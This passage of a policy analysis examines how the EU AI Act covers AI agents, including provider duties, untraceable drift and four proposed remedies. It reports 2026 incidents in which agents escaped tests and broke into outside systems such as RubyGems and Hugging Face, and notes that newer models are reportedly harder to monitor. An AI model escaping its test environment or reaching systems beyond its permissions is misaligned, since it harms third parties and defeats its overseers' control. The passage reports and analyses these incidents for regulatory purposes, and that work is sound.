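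Regulators also cannot enforce the Act against the operators of some tools that a high-risk agent finds for itself. Article 72(2) requires the provider's monitoring to include, where relevant, the agent's interaction with other AI systems. But as Nannini and colleagues observe, the Act has no mechanism to make the operators of those tools cooperate; it only encourages them to do so in Recital 88.

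### What the Commission and its critics claim

The European Commission's preliminary view is that the Act's existing definitions cover agents. It adds that the ban on harmful manipulation applies to them, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. In September 2026, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission also told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

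A broad definition can bring an agent under the rules without making clear what they require, such as what effective human oversight means for an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour. The duties that last throughout a model's life also fall on the model's developer, so a software company that builds an office assistant on another company's model has no comparable duties unless the assistant is high-risk.

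Gardhouse and Oueslati agree that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. Some of their examples are:

- **Accuracy:** the requirement presupposes a correct answer, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention.
- **Data:** the rules presuppose a finite set of data that exists before release, while agents keep taking in more.
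- **Oversight:** a stop button presupposes a safe state to return to, and an agent may already have placed an order that nobody can undo.
- **Misuse:** agent providers have to meet only general cybersecurity requirements, and the attacks that the Act lists do not mention planted instructions.

Changes B and D fit the second and third examples well, because the personnel data arrive after release and nobody can take back an uploaded contract. The other two examples are weaker. The accuracy problem is not specific to agents, since software that ranks job applicants often has no single correct answer either. The Act's list of attacks could well cover planted instructions, since it includes inputs designed to make a model err.

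Gardhouse and Oueslati also wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, with Noam Kolt, so it is not independent of their shorter article. The longer work adds that providers have a lot of discretion, that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office may delay action, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. It concludes that policymakers must change course soon. The shorter article recommends only technical standards and official guidance under the present Act. If those would close the gaps, the Act's wording is flexible enough, and the disagreement with the Commission is mostly about how much work remains.

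### Whether untraceable drift makes an agent unlawful

Nannini and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A provider may sell a high-risk system only if it can show that the system meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, and can monitor it afterwards.
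2. These requirements apply for as long as the system is in use.
3. If an agent's drift is untraceable, the provider cannot tell when the agent has left the range of behaviour it assessed.
4. A provider that cannot tell this cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements.

Therefore the provider may not sell the agent.

The first two steps are sound, at least once the high-risk duties apply. Article 15 expressly requires consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle.

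The third step depends on what "untraceable" means. If monthly tests show that an agent is refusing fewer harmful requests, the provider knows enough to suspend it, even if it cannot work out which saved memory caused the drift. The argument is much more convincing for drift that the provider cannot detect than for drift it can detect but cannot explain.

A provider can also show compliance by limiting what the agent can do, which the fourth step leaves out. A boiler maker does not have to know the pressure at every moment if a valve opens before the pressure becomes dangerous. Similarly, if the harness blocks the transfer of any file that a person has not approved, the provider can show that drift will not lead to unapproved transfers, even if it cannot trace the drift. Limits like this do not keep a ranking fair, so the conclusion is strongest for agents such as a recruitment agent with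 a lasting memory.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Nannini and colleagues set a lower standard. They write that before sale a provider must have identified the risks, documented how it reduces them and set up monitoring that detects when those measures are insufficient, but need not have solved these problems. An agent with some unexplained drift could meet this standard only if the monitoring detects the drift. The two passages are consistent only if "untraceable" means undetectable.

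It is still an open legal question whether an agent's drift counts as "foreseen" when the provider can set bounds on it but can't predict its path within them. If it does, the provider could include that drift in the original assessment, which would narrow the claim further. Even if the claim is correct, some unlawful sales would still go ahead, because most providers assess their own systems.

### How the EU responded to the incidents of 2026

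The EU first used its new powers over model developers in response to incidents in which agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Soares reports.

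Incident reporting had already gone wrong. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

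On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to these cases, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

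The official's reading makes practical sense, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it is harder to reconcile with a law built around "placing on the market", and a court may have to decide. An assessment due at release would also have come too late for these incidents, regardless of any later changes to the model, because the harm happened during testing.

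On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

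The October headlines about an investigation may have been exaggerated, since Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and investigations as a possible later one. The Commission had apparently not found a breach or imposed a fine by early December.

Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes seem not to know what their agents are doing, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. This weakens the view that stricter enforcement would be enough, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

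Others want the EU to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups ask EU leaders to use all the Act's powers, including fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Hungary had earlier proposed requiring independent evaluators inside the laboratories. These evaluators might catch an escape during testing, but they would not see a customer connect a personnel database. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for its advice, so they may yet get separate attention.

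### Four remedies compared

The main proposals would treat changes B and D quite differently.

| Remedy | B: personnel database | D: file-conversion account | Main cost | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guidance and standards | Clarifies when a high-risk assistant needs a new assessment | The same, with no effect on an ordinary assistant | Little money, but long delays | National authorities, or the AI Office for some agents |
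| Duties tied to actions and permissions | Limits the assistant to the records a task needs | Holds each file until someone approves it | New software and more interruptions | Product-safety and data protection authorities |
| Authorisation that can be withdrawn | Requires consent before the connection | Suspends the assistant until the account is closed | Many expert reviewers | A licensing authority |
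| Deployer duties and liability | Makes the employer assess the effect on staff | Makes the employer answer for a leak | Falls on deployers, including small ones | National authorities and courts |

Duties tied to actions seem the best answer to change D, because they can stop the first file from leaving and can apply regardless of the assistant's risk class. Guidance is the quickest answer to change B in a high-risk system, because it needs no new law.

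Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards for high-risk systems to explain how oversight, data management and accuracy apply to agents. They also want the AI Office to tell model developers which uses of their models in agents they should foresee, and who is responsible for risks that arise only when agents interact. For change B, a worked example could state that adding sickness records to a recruitment agent calls for new bias tests.

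Change D is harder. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standards of January 2026 did not cover tools that an agent finds while running. Following an official standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance only on the points the standard covers, so the provider would have to judge such an account for itself. Enforcement would also be uneven because, according to Mondaq, the AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities oversee most others. Two office assistants with identical tools could therefore be overseen by different authorities.

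**Duties tied to actions and permissions.** Nannini and colleagues propose giving a high-risk agent login details only for the action it is about to take, and authorising each use of a tool separately. With change B, the assistant could then look up one phone number without holding a password that also opens the sickness records. With change D, each conversion would wait for approval. A new law could extend such duties to agents that are not high-risk. The Spanish data protection authority's "rule of 2" is already a step in this direction for personal data.

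No ready-made software does this for platforms with hundreds of tools. Approvals also slow the work, although the harness could hold back only the steps that depend on the pending one and let the assistant continue with the rest. Simple rules can be crude, because a rule that every payment needs approval treats a routine invoice like a large transfer to a suspicious recipient. Nannini and colleagues prefer to calculate the risk of each action as it arises, which is more precise but would be much harder for an authority to check than a fixed rule.

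At present, a high-risk system usually stays on the market unless an authority acts against it. Under a continuing authorisation, which could be withdrawn, the provider would have to keep showing that the system met the conditions of the authorisation. It could list the permitted data sources and outside recipients, so changes B and D would need consent in advance.

This would require a lot of staff. If a country had 5,000 high-risk agents and each needed ten working days of review a year, the authority would need about 230 full-time reviewers. The authority would also need to be able to withdraw permission from one customer's copy without shutting down the others. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted by Soares, doubts that even the existing powers over models can achieve much, because a provider can say that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different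 model.

The deployer connected the database and its manager approved the account, so it makes sense to hold the deployer responsible for both. The Commission has published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers of high-risk systems must make. Uuk reports that these deployers will have to use the final version and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. An ordinary retailer does not have this duty, so it could connect its personnel database without making the assessment.

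Liability law could cover deployers and providers that these duties miss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. Nannini and colleagues consider failure to meet the AI Act's requirements strong evidence of a defect. However, the Directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, so the company in change D could not use it to claim compensation for its leaked contracts. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, so other claims are left to 27 national legal systems.

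Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis that found traditional insurers excluding AI from their cover, so insurers may not press companies to check their agents' accounts. They also cite a warning that the person who oversees a system can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A manager who has to approve 30 requests a day would be in that position.
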